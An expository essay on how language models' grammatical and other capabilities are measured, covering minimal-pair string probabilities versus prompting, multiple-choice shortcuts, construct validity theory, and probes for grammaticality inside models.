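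Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that prompts did far better than string probabilities in some models with well under 70 billion parameters. The two sentences in each of his 282 pairs differ only in which word is stressed. If Mary gave her teacher a book and nothing else, and also gave a book to a friend, *Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK* is true and *Mary only gave her TEACHER a book* is false. He marked the stress with capitals, bold and similar devices, and tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. String probabilities beat chance in every model and beat prompts in the small ones. But in the larger Gemma 4 models, from 12 billion parameters up, at least one version of the prompted forced choice scored much higher than string probabilities. The best score was 95.3%.

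Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom put words in capitals or bold unless the text before them does. In a forced-choice prompt, the model only reads the capitals, so it doesn't matter how rarely it would write them. This explanation is incomplete, because both sentences in a pair contain a stressed word, and the rarity of capitals would cancel out unless it affected some words or positions more than others. Still, consistent with the explanation's prediction, string probabilities lost more accuracy than the forced choice did when Pasternak replaced the capitals with random symbols, as in *$:#book#:$*. The number of cases in which the forced choice was significantly better rose from 5 to 12 out of 34.

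### Models that produce better than they choose

Choosing should be easier than producing in all these comparisons, but West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Generative AI Paradox* that producing is often easier for language models, at least by human standards. People can usually recognise a good answer before they can write one. Models learn by reproducing expert text, so they might learn to write good answers without learning to tell them from bad ones.

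West and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. On ten of them, at least one model did better than people at producing answers but worse at choosing among them. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong ones were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did well with both kinds. The models also made mistakes about their own writing. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

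Hu and Frank reply that the choices may have been hard because West and colleagues used deliberately misleading options. The results on summaries fit this explanation, since changing only the wrong options lowered GPT-4's score from 100% to 19%. But West and colleagues built such options for only two of the 13 datasets, and people handled them, so misleading options don't explain the whole pattern.

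The scoring may explain more of it. Human judges accepted any good answer that a model produced, whereas only one option counted in the multiple-choice version. A model could write an excellent summary and still fail to find the subtle error in someone else's. Proofreading is a different skill from summarising, so a low score on it doesn't show that the model can't summarise.

In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared how well 14 newer models judge answers with how well they produce them on the same items. They report that most models judge better than they produce, but some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. On questions with a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?", Mistral 7B rejected the assumption in 2% of its own answers to one set of prompts. It scored just over 30% at judging whether a given answer had rejected the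 assumption, but random guessing among the three possible verdicts would have scored 33%.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern on a task that required choosing between words like *the* and *a*. They filled every blank correctly but judged only 86% and 82% of completed sentences correctly, respectively. Sieker and Zarrieß count filling the blank as production, but the prompt supplied both words, so it was a forced choice. The result is therefore another case where comparing options was easier than judging a single sentence.

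On a logic task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge because the scoring program could parse only 5% of its replies. Following the answer format was a task demand, and the model's failure to meet it made the score almost useless as a measure of its logic.

### What follows when formats disagree

A result bears most directly on the capability that the test format requires. String probabilities test preference, prompts test judgement, and production tests whether the model writes the right answer unaided. If a small model prefers the right sentence but answers grammar questions at random, its probabilities carry information about grammar that its answers don't, but it can't help a student who asks which of two sentences is correct. If Gemma 4 answers correctly but its string probabilities favour the right sentence by less, it can help the student, and the smaller margins are poor evidence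 that it hasn't learned how stress works.

Hu and Frank recommend considering which demands a test adds. They treat measuring string probability as less demanding than asking the model a question, because it matches what models learn to do. Measuring string probability works well for small base models. Large chat models have little trouble understanding the question, while their string probabilities still depend on length, word frequency and style. The format with the fewest irrelevant influences can therefore differ between models.

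Song and colleagues warn against confusing prompted answers with a model's direct knowledge of language. Pasternak replies that a language model has to interpret its input as well as continue it, and that these two tasks may draw on different knowledge. If so, prompts test something closer to comprehension and string probabilities something closer to production, and neither is the true measure of what a model knows about language. Researchers who study closed models often have to use prompts because they can't get string probabilities. OpenAI, for example, stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary strings for one of its main models in 2023.

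To find out whether a capability can be elicited, a model that fails in one format should be tested in another, even if researchers say they have removed the knowledge. But each added format gives the model another chance to succeed by luck. A model that guesses on 20 pairs has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. If it guesses independently in each of nine formats, it has a 17% chance of reaching 15 in at least one. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the best format on one set of pairs and reporting its score on another set.

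## Right choices for the wrong reasons

Testing on fresh pairs guards against luck, but not against a shortcut, a cue that picks out the right option without the relevant knowledge.

### Common words and familiar sequences

The simplest shortcut is to choose the more common word. A model can prefer *himself* to *themselves* for this reason, just as it can prefer *moon* to *moons*, without connecting the pronoun to a noun. A model that always picks the more common pronoun will score well if most of the nouns in the test are singular, but only 50% if half the pairs need *themselves*.

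Another remedy is to keep the pronoun and change the context. In the reflexive-pronoun experiment that Niu and Penn re-examined, the researchers compared the probability of *herself* after *The girl said that the mother saw* and after *The girl said that the mothers saw*. The overall frequency of *herself* is the same in both cases, so it can't explain a difference between the two probabilities.

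Models can also exploit short, familiar word sequences. To see how far these go, Warstadt and colleagues ran BLiMP on a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. It scored 61.2% overall, but its results varied a lot:

| Area of grammar | 5-gram | GPT-2 | Individual people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular forms (*broke* or *broken*) | 79.5% | 84.1% | 97.0% |
| Argument structure (*disturbing Mark* or *boasting Mark*) | 71.9% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
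| Agreement within a noun phrase (*that chair*) | 70.0% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Agreement of words like *themselves* | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% |

GPT-2's 84.1% accuracy on irregular forms is weak evidence that it has learned more than which words tend to appear next to each other, since *Aaron broken* is a rare sequence. Its 99.6% accuracy on words like *themselves* is much harder to explain that way.

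*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) points out that the 5-gram model's 60.3% on subject-verb agreement combines two opposite results. In four of the six sets, the subject comes right before the verb, and the 5-gram model scored close to the neural models. In the other two, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, and it scored far below chance. Only those two sets can show that a model has learned a pattern longer than a few words. Even they don't show that the pattern is grammatical, because "agree with the first noun" gives the right answer in every pair.

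Local sequences can't explain the best recent scores. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, reports that the best model matches or beats people in 7 of 11 BLiMP categories.

### A thousand versions of one sentence

A program generates the 1,000 pairs in each BLiMP set by filling a template with different words. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule for each set, using only the order or presence of words. They did the same for Zorro, a similar test with a smaller vocabulary, meant for models trained on speech to children. Choosing the sentence whose third-last word is *the* solves one whole Zorro set, and choosing the one with *more* or *fewer* solves another. The rules averaged 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP, above GPT-2's 81.5%.

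But the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the rules. A base model scored on string probabilities gets no labels marking which sentences count as correct, and there is no obvious reason it would favour sentences with *the* in third-last place. So the rules show that the test can be passed with little grammar, but not that models pass it this way. A model is more likely to use such a rule if it has trained on labelled pairs from the same templates, because it can learn the rule from the labels.

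Pairs that repeat the same wording also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If an accident of wording favours the right sentence in one pair, it may do so in all 1,000.

### Shortcuts in multiple choice

Cloze scoring can produce a right answer by accident when a wrong answer has several wordings. As Katz explains, a model divides its probability among surface variants such as *Paris* and *PARIS*, a problem known as surface form competition. Suppose a question asks which country Ghent is in, and a model gives these probabilities:

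- *Belgium*: 30%
- *the Netherlands*: 25%
- *Netherlands*: 20%
- *Holland*: 15%

If the options are *Belgium*, *the Netherlands*, *France* and *Germany*, the model gets the question right, although it gives the wrong country twice the probability of the right one. If the question were about Utrecht, the same split could make the model choose the wrong answer.

Researchers can add up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings, if they can list them all. Or they can show the options and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, which have no synonyms, but the model may be biased towards one letter. Suppose it can answer 20% of the questions and picks C for the rest, and C happens to be right for 40% of those. It scores 52%. Repeating every question with the correct option in each of the four positions lowers the score to 40%, the same as if the model guessed at random on the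 questions it can't answer. Giving credit only when the model is right in all four positions lowers the score to 20%, the share of questions it can answer.

Sometimes the options alone reveal the answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave models only the options from three multiple-choice tests, after a few solved examples in the same format. In one example from the paper, the task is to find all the zeros of a polynomial, and the options are "1", "2", "2, 3" and "6". Someone who knows no algebra might pick "2, 3" because it is the only option with two numbers, and would be right.

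The researchers gave four models only the answer choices from ARC (school science), MMLU (a wide range of academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a short description continues). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common correct letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Meta's LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

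Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations for these results:

- **Memorised answers.** They showed the question with blank options, or with the correct option repeated four times, so that only a memory of the right letter could help. The models barely beat the baseline, and only once.
- **Cues in single options.** They had models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, this worked less well than seeing all the options together, so the models were probably also comparing them.
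- **Guessing the question.** They had models work out a likely question from the options and then answer it. Accuracy was similar to that of the options-only prompt. In 43 ARC cases, LLaMA chose the right answer and its invented question had an answer among the options. In 42% of these, the question meant the same as the original.

The third result suggests that a model that chooses correctly without seeing the question may not be cheating. Someone who sees the answer options *fuel*, *energy*, *matter* and *electricity* might guess that the question is about what heat and light are forms of, but only if they know some physics.

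A model that scores well without the question may still use the question when it has one. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) describes a better test of whether a model uses the question, with 820 questions in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options but different right answers, so a model that always picks the same option from the same two gets exactly half right. Researchers have also audited WMDP's biology questions for shortcuts.

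### Repairing multiple choice

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) criticises multiple-choice tests for more than allowing shortcuts. They test whether a model can recognise an answer, but most people ask models to write something. Balepur and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of the queries in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked for an evaluation or comparison. Existing tests also contain questions that have leaked into training data, and some that have no correct answer.

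They propose several ways to improve multiple-choice tests, drawn from education research. Test writers could remove the options and ask for a short answer, or keep them and ask the model to justify its choice. They could check questions against the rubrics that professional examiners use, and use statistical models of item difficulty to find bad or easy questions. They could also penalise wrong answers and let models abstain.

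Removing the answer options eliminates every shortcut that depends on them, but someone then has to decide which wordings count as correct. Penalties for wrong answers help much less, because they are designed to discourage guessing, and a good shortcut is much more accurate than a guess. With a third of a point deducted for each mistake, LLaMA would still score 0.585 − 0.415/3, or about 0.45 points per question, on HellaSwag using only the options.

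### Subtracting a baseline preference

In minimal pairs, researchers can deal with some unwanted preferences by adding two more sentences:

- a: *I know who you talked with yesterday.*
- b: *I know who you talked with Mary yesterday.* (ungrammatical)
- c: *I know that you talked with yesterday.* (ungrammatical)
- d: *I know that you talked with Mary yesterday.*

After *who*, the sentence needs a gap, a place where the object of *with* is missing. After *that*, it must not have one. The measure is

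[log P(a) − log P(b)] − [log P(c) − log P(d)]

Researchers usually take these probabilities at the first word that shows whether there is a gap, which is *yesterday* in a and c and *Mary* in b and d. Suppose a model gives *yesterday* a log-probability of −10 and *Mary* −5, and adds 2 to either word when it is grammatical. The values for a, b, c and d are then −8, −5, −10 and −3. Comparing only a and b gives −8 − (−5) = −3, a failure. The full measure also subtracts the difference between c and d, which is −10 − (−3) = −7, and gives −3 − (−7) = 4, a success. Both differences include the five-point preference for *Mary*, so it cancels and leaves the two-point effect of grammar counted twice.

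The subtraction also reveals false successes. A model that prefers *yesterday* by the same amount after *who* and *that* passes on a and b but scores zero on the full measure. However, the subtraction doesn't remove anything that affects only one bracket.

### The dispute over parasitic gaps

Some linguists argue that children end up knowing more grammar than they could learn from what they hear, so part of it must be innate. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy challenged this by showing that language models, which presumably have no innate grammar, learn how *who* and gaps go together. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied with a harder case:

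- *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon.*
- *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon.* (ungrammatical)

The grammatical sentence means that John's talking to someone is going to annoy that person. It has one gap after *to* and another after *annoy*. A gap isn't normally allowed inside a subject like *John's talking to*, but the second gap makes the first acceptable, so linguists call the first gap parasitic.

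Lan and colleagues generated 8,064 sets of four sentences from templates and tested seven models. In the direct comparison of *soon* with *you* after *who*, GPT-2 was right 5.6% of the time and the best model, GPT-3, 40.9%. The researchers worried that a general preference for *you* might be hiding what the models had learned, so they also used the four-sentence measure. It raised the scores of all but one model. GPT-2 reached 68.8%, which the researchers still considered modest for a model trained on roughly ten lifetimes' worth of language.

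The researchers also retrained a Wikipedia-trained model with 200 additional example sentences. Its four-sentence score rose from 14.4% to 65.5%, which suggests that the original text had too few useful examples, though they call this conclusion tentative.

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2. They kept the critical word the same and changed only *who* to *that*. In one pair, *The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely* becomes ungrammatical when *that* replaces *who*. On average, *who* made the words after the second gap about six times as probable as *that* did. When an object filled the second gap, *who* made the object less probable, again as it should.

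| Measure | What it compares | What it controls for | Lan and colleagues' sentences | New sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct preference | Gap or object, after *who* | The preceding words | 5.6% | 51.5% |
| Four-sentence measure | That preference after *who* and after *that* | Also the frequency of the critical words | 68.8% | 87.9% |
| Effect of *who* | The same critical word after *who* and after *that* | The frequency of that word | Not reported | Right direction on average in all four tests |

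The direct preference was a poor measure on the original sentences. The words that filled the gap, such as *you*, were on average 11.5 bits more probable than words like *soon*, a factor of nearly 3,000. That difference could easily hide an effect of grammar.

The other two measures are closer than the dispute suggests. Rearranging the formula gives

[log P(a) − log P(c)] + [log P(d) − log P(b)]

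The first bracket is the effect of *who* on the word after the gap, and the second is its effect on the object. So the four-sentence measure adds up two comparisons of the kind Pistotti and colleagues prefer. In one of the original items, *who* correctly made *soon* more probable by 0.36 bits, but wrongly made *you* more probable by 1.63 bits. The total is −1.27, so the model fails the item, although it passes the comparison for *soon* alone. Separate comparisons show where the model goes wrong, and they are cleaner in the new sentences because the original *that* sentences had an extra name filling the first gap.

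The change of measure can't be the main reason for the new verdict, though, because GPT-2's four-sentence score also rose on the new sentences, from 68.8% to 87.9%. Pistotti and colleagues blame the lower score on flaws in the original sentences, such as *John's talking to*, which can also be read as *John is talking to*. But when they removed the sentences with this ambiguity in a companion paper, *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025), the score rose only to 72.9%. Something else about the new sentences must have helped more, perhaps their simpler subjects, such as *the story about*. With only 33 new items, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

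The standard for success also changed. Lan and colleagues looked for a high share of correct items, while Pistotti and colleagues tested whether the average effect differed significantly from zero. A model can meet the second standard while failing on many items.

GPT-2 could also pass all four of the new tests with a crude heuristic that predicts a missing object somewhere after *who*, whatever comes in between. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their four-sentence measure has a similar weakness. The contrast between the sentences with and without a second gap after *who* defines a parasitic gap, and GPT-2 was at chance on that direct comparison even with the new sentences. The new results are good evidence that GPT-2 connects *who* with later gaps in complicated sentences, but weaker evidence that it has learned the rule for parasitic gaps.

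Larger models do better, and *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 judges English parasitic gaps almost perfectly. But GPT-4 learned from far more text than any child hears, so this result is little evidence of what children could learn. The small models matter more for that question, and Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, still cite the failure of Lan and colleagues' models trained on speech to children. Pistotti and colleagues retested only GPT-2, not those models.

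### People use cues too

People also rely on shortcuts. Speakers in a hurry sometimes say *The keys to the cabinet is*, wrongly matching the verb to the nearest noun, and students can pass multiple-choice exams without fully understanding the subject. It would be unfair to deny that a model has a capability just because it uses cues that people also use.

Relying on a cue weakens the evidence for a capability if the cue would fail in the situations the claim covers. A model that chooses *himself* after *Carlos* relies on a cue in the name, but most ordinary text about Carlos contains the same cue. Matching the verb to the nearest noun works in *These casseroles disgust Kayla* but fails in *The keys to the cabinet are here*, so it can't support a claim about agreement in general. Picking the only option with two numbers doesn't help a model find the zeros of a polynomial when a user asks for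 them without giving any options.

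## Construct validity: what else must hold before the score measures the capability

We can't tell from a score alone what caused it, since a high score can come from a shortcut and a low one from a task demand. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, only how people respond to tests meant to reveal them. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to argue that a test measures such an attribute, which they called a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its users say it measures.

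### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But if a psychologist says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, because ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

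If the test measures anxiety, its scores should correlate with other people's ratings of how tense someone is (0.45 in the example), with how badly people think while receiving electric shocks (0.55), and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68). If it measures ambition, its scores should correlate with social class and career aims, but they hardly do. The case for anxiety rests on all these results, including the negligible correlations.

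Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect constructs to each other and to observations. People who assume different networks will draw different conclusions from the same data. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it does not. The same happens when one researcher uses "knows agreement" to mean that a model prefers the right verb and another uses it to mean that the model writes the right verb.

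A failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not what. Song and colleagues found that string probabilities and prompts often differ on which minimal pairs are hard. By Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning, the fault could lie in either measure or in the assumption that both measure the same thing. Pasternak suggests an explanation of the last kind, that prompts test comprehension and string probabilities test production.

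Cronbach and Meehl also wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity, so at most 84% is relevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory measure of creativity, a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is 36%.

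Researchers could make this estimate with margins. If the margins in a set of agreement pairs correlated at 0.40 with how much more common one verb form is than the other, at least 16% of their reliable variation would come from something other than agreement. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow the 1955 advice to make such estimates, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown.

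### Evidence for a minimal-pair test

Four kinds of evidence can support the claim that a test measures a capability. The table applies them to a test of subject-verb agreement.

| Evidence | General requirement | For agreement pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same thing | The model also gets these pairs right when someone asks about them |
| Discriminant | Scores don't follow measures of other things | Margins don't depend on which word is more common |
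| Content | The items cover everything the claim is about | The pairs include rare verbs and distant subjects |
| Criterion | Scores predict the performance that matters | The model makes few agreement errors in its own writing |

The convergent evidence for minimal pairs is mixed, because margins tend to follow human ratings, but string probabilities and prompts often give different results. Discriminant evidence has to come from the design of the pairs, as in the four-sentence measure. As for content evidence, MultiBLiMP tests only agreement, and GPT-2 got a higher agreement score with BLiMP's verbs than with a longer list of verbs. Newman and colleagues weighted a score by how likely GPT-2 was to use each verb, which comes closer to criterion evidence. For dangerous knowledge, the criterion is how much the model helps someone progress on a real task.

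Training can also show what a test measures. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the rule that if coaching raises both test scores and schoolwork, the test may well measure intellectual functioning, but if coaching raises only the test scores, the test is a poor measure of it. Likewise, if training a model on BLiMP's templates raises its score but the model still makes as many agreement errors in its writing, the new score is a poor measure of agreement.

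### Tests that cover too little or pick up something else

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a test can go wrong. It can cover too little of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores can also depend on something outside the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). This outside factor can make the test too hard, as when students who know the history do badly on a history exam because they read poorly. It can also make the test too easy, as when some students already know the passage in a reading test. In tests of language models, irrelevant difficulty comes from task demands and irrelevant easiness comes from shortcuts.

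Messick thinks every test, to some degree, both leaves out part of what it is meant to measure and measures something else as well. BLiMP's sets on subject-verb agreement have both faults, because most of them put the subject right next to the verb, which leaves out harder cases and makes shortcuts easier. Correcting one fault can make the other worse. For example, longer sentences would cover more of the grammar but would also make the model keep track of more words.

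Whether a skill is irrelevant depends on the claim. Messick's example is the ability to explain mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers' standards describe. Similarly, a model must understand a question about grammar to answer it, but that understanding is irrelevant to whether the model has learned agreement. Messick therefore treats validity as a property of how the scores are interpreted, not of the test. The same BLiMP score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

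### The capability as a cause of the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity*, propose a simpler and stricter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations alone can't establish this. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but differences in reading ability don't cause differences in shoe size, so shoe size isn't a valid measure of reading ability.

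For a language model, the definition requires something inside the model that amounts to knowledge of agreement, such as a record of whether the subject is singular. Changing that record must change the margin. A test built from pairs like *The moon emerges* and *The moons emerges* wouldn't be valid for a model that just prefers the more common noun, even if it scored 100%.

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, uses "construct" only for systematic patterns in a model's responses, to avoid claims about an underlying mental state. This cautious usage conflicts with Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity, because a pattern can't cause the responses that make it up, so no test could be valid for it. One can accept Borsboom and colleagues' definition without attributing a mind to the model, because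 a record of whether the subject is singular or plural is just a state of the network.

The two views recommend much of the same research. Cronbach and Meehl count experiments that change the attribute among the stronger kinds of evidence, and Messick thinks studying the process behind the responses may be the most informative. Even without such research, Cronbach and Meehl hold that a rich enough set of confirmed predictions can still justify the interpretation, whereas Borsboom and colleagues argue that validity depends on a causal fact that those predictions may fail to reveal.

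### What benchmark builders report

Many benchmarks fall short of either standard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. Then 29 experts selected the final 445 and answered a detailed questionnaire about each.

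| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used multiple choice for at least some items | 40.0% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
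| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Convergent evidence requires a comparison with a similar benchmark, and only about a third of the papers made one. The 53.4% is also a lenient count, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Where papers defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness".

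These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer read 46 of the papers, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Researchers should define what they are measuring, keep unrelated demands out of the test, choose representative items and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They should also check whether test questions have leaked into training data, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors, and argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid. One of their examples is exams that students sit without a calculator. Examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it does with awkward numbers.

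Most of this advice addresses Messick's two faults, and it would have prevented many of the problems with multiple-choice tests. But a benchmark could meet all eight recommendations even if no one had shown that the capability causes the score.

### Correlations across thousands of models

Kearns (2025), a co-author of the review, tried to measure construct validity from benchmark scores alone. The master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BBH. If two subtasks draw on the same capability, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and scores on the two should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on unrelated subtasks.

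The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It was as high as 0.93 for two subtasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list, and as low as 0.11 for *Sports understanding* and *Web of lies*. Larger models do better on nearly everything, which by itself makes scores correlate. If two scores each correlate at 0.7 with size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the overlap between subtasks, though better training data could also raise a model's scores on all the subtasks.

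Kearns then used factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain many test scores by a few hidden variables:

score on a subtask = sum over factors of (loading × the model's level on that factor) + error

A factor's loading on a subtask is how strongly the factor affects that subtask. In an ordinary five-factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across subtasks, and it rose with model size. Kearns then used a version in which model size influences the factors and scores follow an S-shaped curve. In that version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was a stand-in for model size.

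The thesis's own results make this doubtful. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave nearly the same factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve seems to have broken up the general factor, rather than the information about size. All three new factors still rise with size.

Kearns also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a subtask left out of the analysis. They beat an existing method on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about 18% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The average error fell from 1.47 to 1.16, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and roughly 70% of the improvement came from one subtask. The method may still prove useful, but so far it gives little reason to think that its factors are real capabilities. Kearns makes no causal claim and suggests that later studies intervene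 on the models.

Even a perfect factor analysis would describe differences between models, not what happens inside any one of them. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, an earlier paper by the three psychologists who proposed the causal definition, explains why. Suppose that people with John's level of intelligence have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. Each of them might succeed on 70% of attempts, or 70% of them might always succeed while the other 30% always fail. Testing many people once each can't distinguish these possibilities, and testing John repeatedly would require erasing his memory between attempts.

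Researchers can reset a language model and repeat a minimal-pair test, but the model will give the same two strings the same margin every time. So a 70% success rate among models of a certain size means that 70% of those models prefer the right string. Similarly, a high correlation between agreement scores and ellipsis scores across thousands of models wouldn't show that any single model handles both in the same way.

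The philosopher Weinberger has argued that a hidden variable cannot cause differences between individuals unless it also operates within them. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replies that this argument shows how strong the assumptions behind these statistical models are. Whoever is right, a claim that a particular language model has learned agreement needs evidence from that model.

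### Looking for grammaticality inside the model

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) collected convergent and discriminant evidence from 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. None of the models had chat training, and all had scored above chance on BLiMP. The study is a good example of such evidence because most of its experiments test a specific rival explanation.

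As a model reads a sentence, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, or vector. Li and Kim took the vector for the final punctuation mark from the model's last layer. They averaged these vectors over grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

θ = average for grammatical sentences − average for ungrammatical sentences

The classifier labelled a new sentence grammatical if θ · x was greater than 0, where x is the sentence's centred vector. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and the averages were (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Then θ is (2, 1). A sentence at (0.5, −0.4) scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0.6, so it counts as grammatical.

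Researchers call such a classifier a probe. A very flexible probe might learn grammar from its training sentences instead of detecting it in the model. This probe is the difference between two averages, so it has little capacity to learn grammar on its own.

| Prediction if the probe detects grammaticality | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It works on unfamiliar material | Build it from linguists' examples, test it on BLiMP's 67 sets | Succeeded on 13% of sets in the worst model and 94% in the best |
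| It transfers between rules | Build it from one of 40 BLiMP sets, test it on each set | Succeeded in about 56% of cases on average |
| It finds nothing before the error | Use the token just before the critical word | No signal beyond noise |
| It doesn't depend on string probability | Build it from improbable grammatical and probable ungrammatical sentences | Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points |
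| It doesn't depend on plausibility | Build it from plausible sentences, test it on implausible ones | Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average |
| It ignores other properties | Test it on plausibility, truth, vividness and the like | Succeeded in about 11% of cases |

The test of string probability is especially convincing. In ordinary pairs, the grammatical sentence is usually more probable. Li and Kim reversed this in the sentences they used to build the probe. If the probe had learned to detect probability, it should have got most of the new sentences wrong, but its accuracy hardly changed.

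This doesn't rule out every explanation based on probability. The probe might be detecting local surprise, since a short ungrammatical sentence can contain one very surprising word and still be more probable overall than a long grammatical one. But a general surprise detector should also react to implausible sentences, and the probe rarely transferred to properties other than grammar.

Some overlap with those properties remained, so Li and Kim tried to remove it. If φ is the direction that separates, say, plausible from implausible sentences, the adjusted probe is

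θ′ = θ − ((θ · φ) / (φ · φ)) × φ

In the two-number example, if φ is (0, 1), the adjusted probe is (2, 0), which ignores the second number. The adjusted probes did about as well as the originals. When Li and Kim instead removed the direction shared with other grammar probes, performance fell to chance.

Li and Kim tested the five models with the strongest results in English and found that probes built from English sentences also worked to some extent in German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. On the two Llama models, the English probes did only slightly worse than probes built in the language being tested, but on OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B they did much worse. A model can therefore have a signal that is shared across languages, but not every capable model does.

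A probe could count as successful in these results with an accuracy of only 55%, because it just had to do significantly better than one built from shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. Even in the five strongest models, the successful English probes averaged only 66.6%. When Li and Kim used the probes to compare the two sentences in a pair, the results ranged from 13.4 points worse than string probability to 6.9 points better, with larger models doing best. Their work is strong evidence that large models encode something common to many rules of grammar, though they describe it as settling whether language models can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A probe this simple and inaccurate can't show how sharp that distinction is.

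### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may never use it. Li and Kim acknowledge that information about grammar in a model's vectors may not affect its output probabilities, and they leave the causal connection to later work. Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity requires that connection in a minimal-pair test.

The order of computation widens the gap. A model assigns a probability to *chairs* before processing it, using its vector for *that*. The last-layer vector for the full stop affects only the prediction of what follows the sentence, so it can't have contributed to the margin. Li and Kim's main results therefore show that models register an error after processing it.

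The margin has to come from vectors before the noun. For example, the vector at *that* could encode that a singular noun should follow. A probe for errors finds nothing there because the error hasn't occurred yet. Researchers would instead need to probe for the noun's expected number, then alter that encoding to see whether the margin changes.

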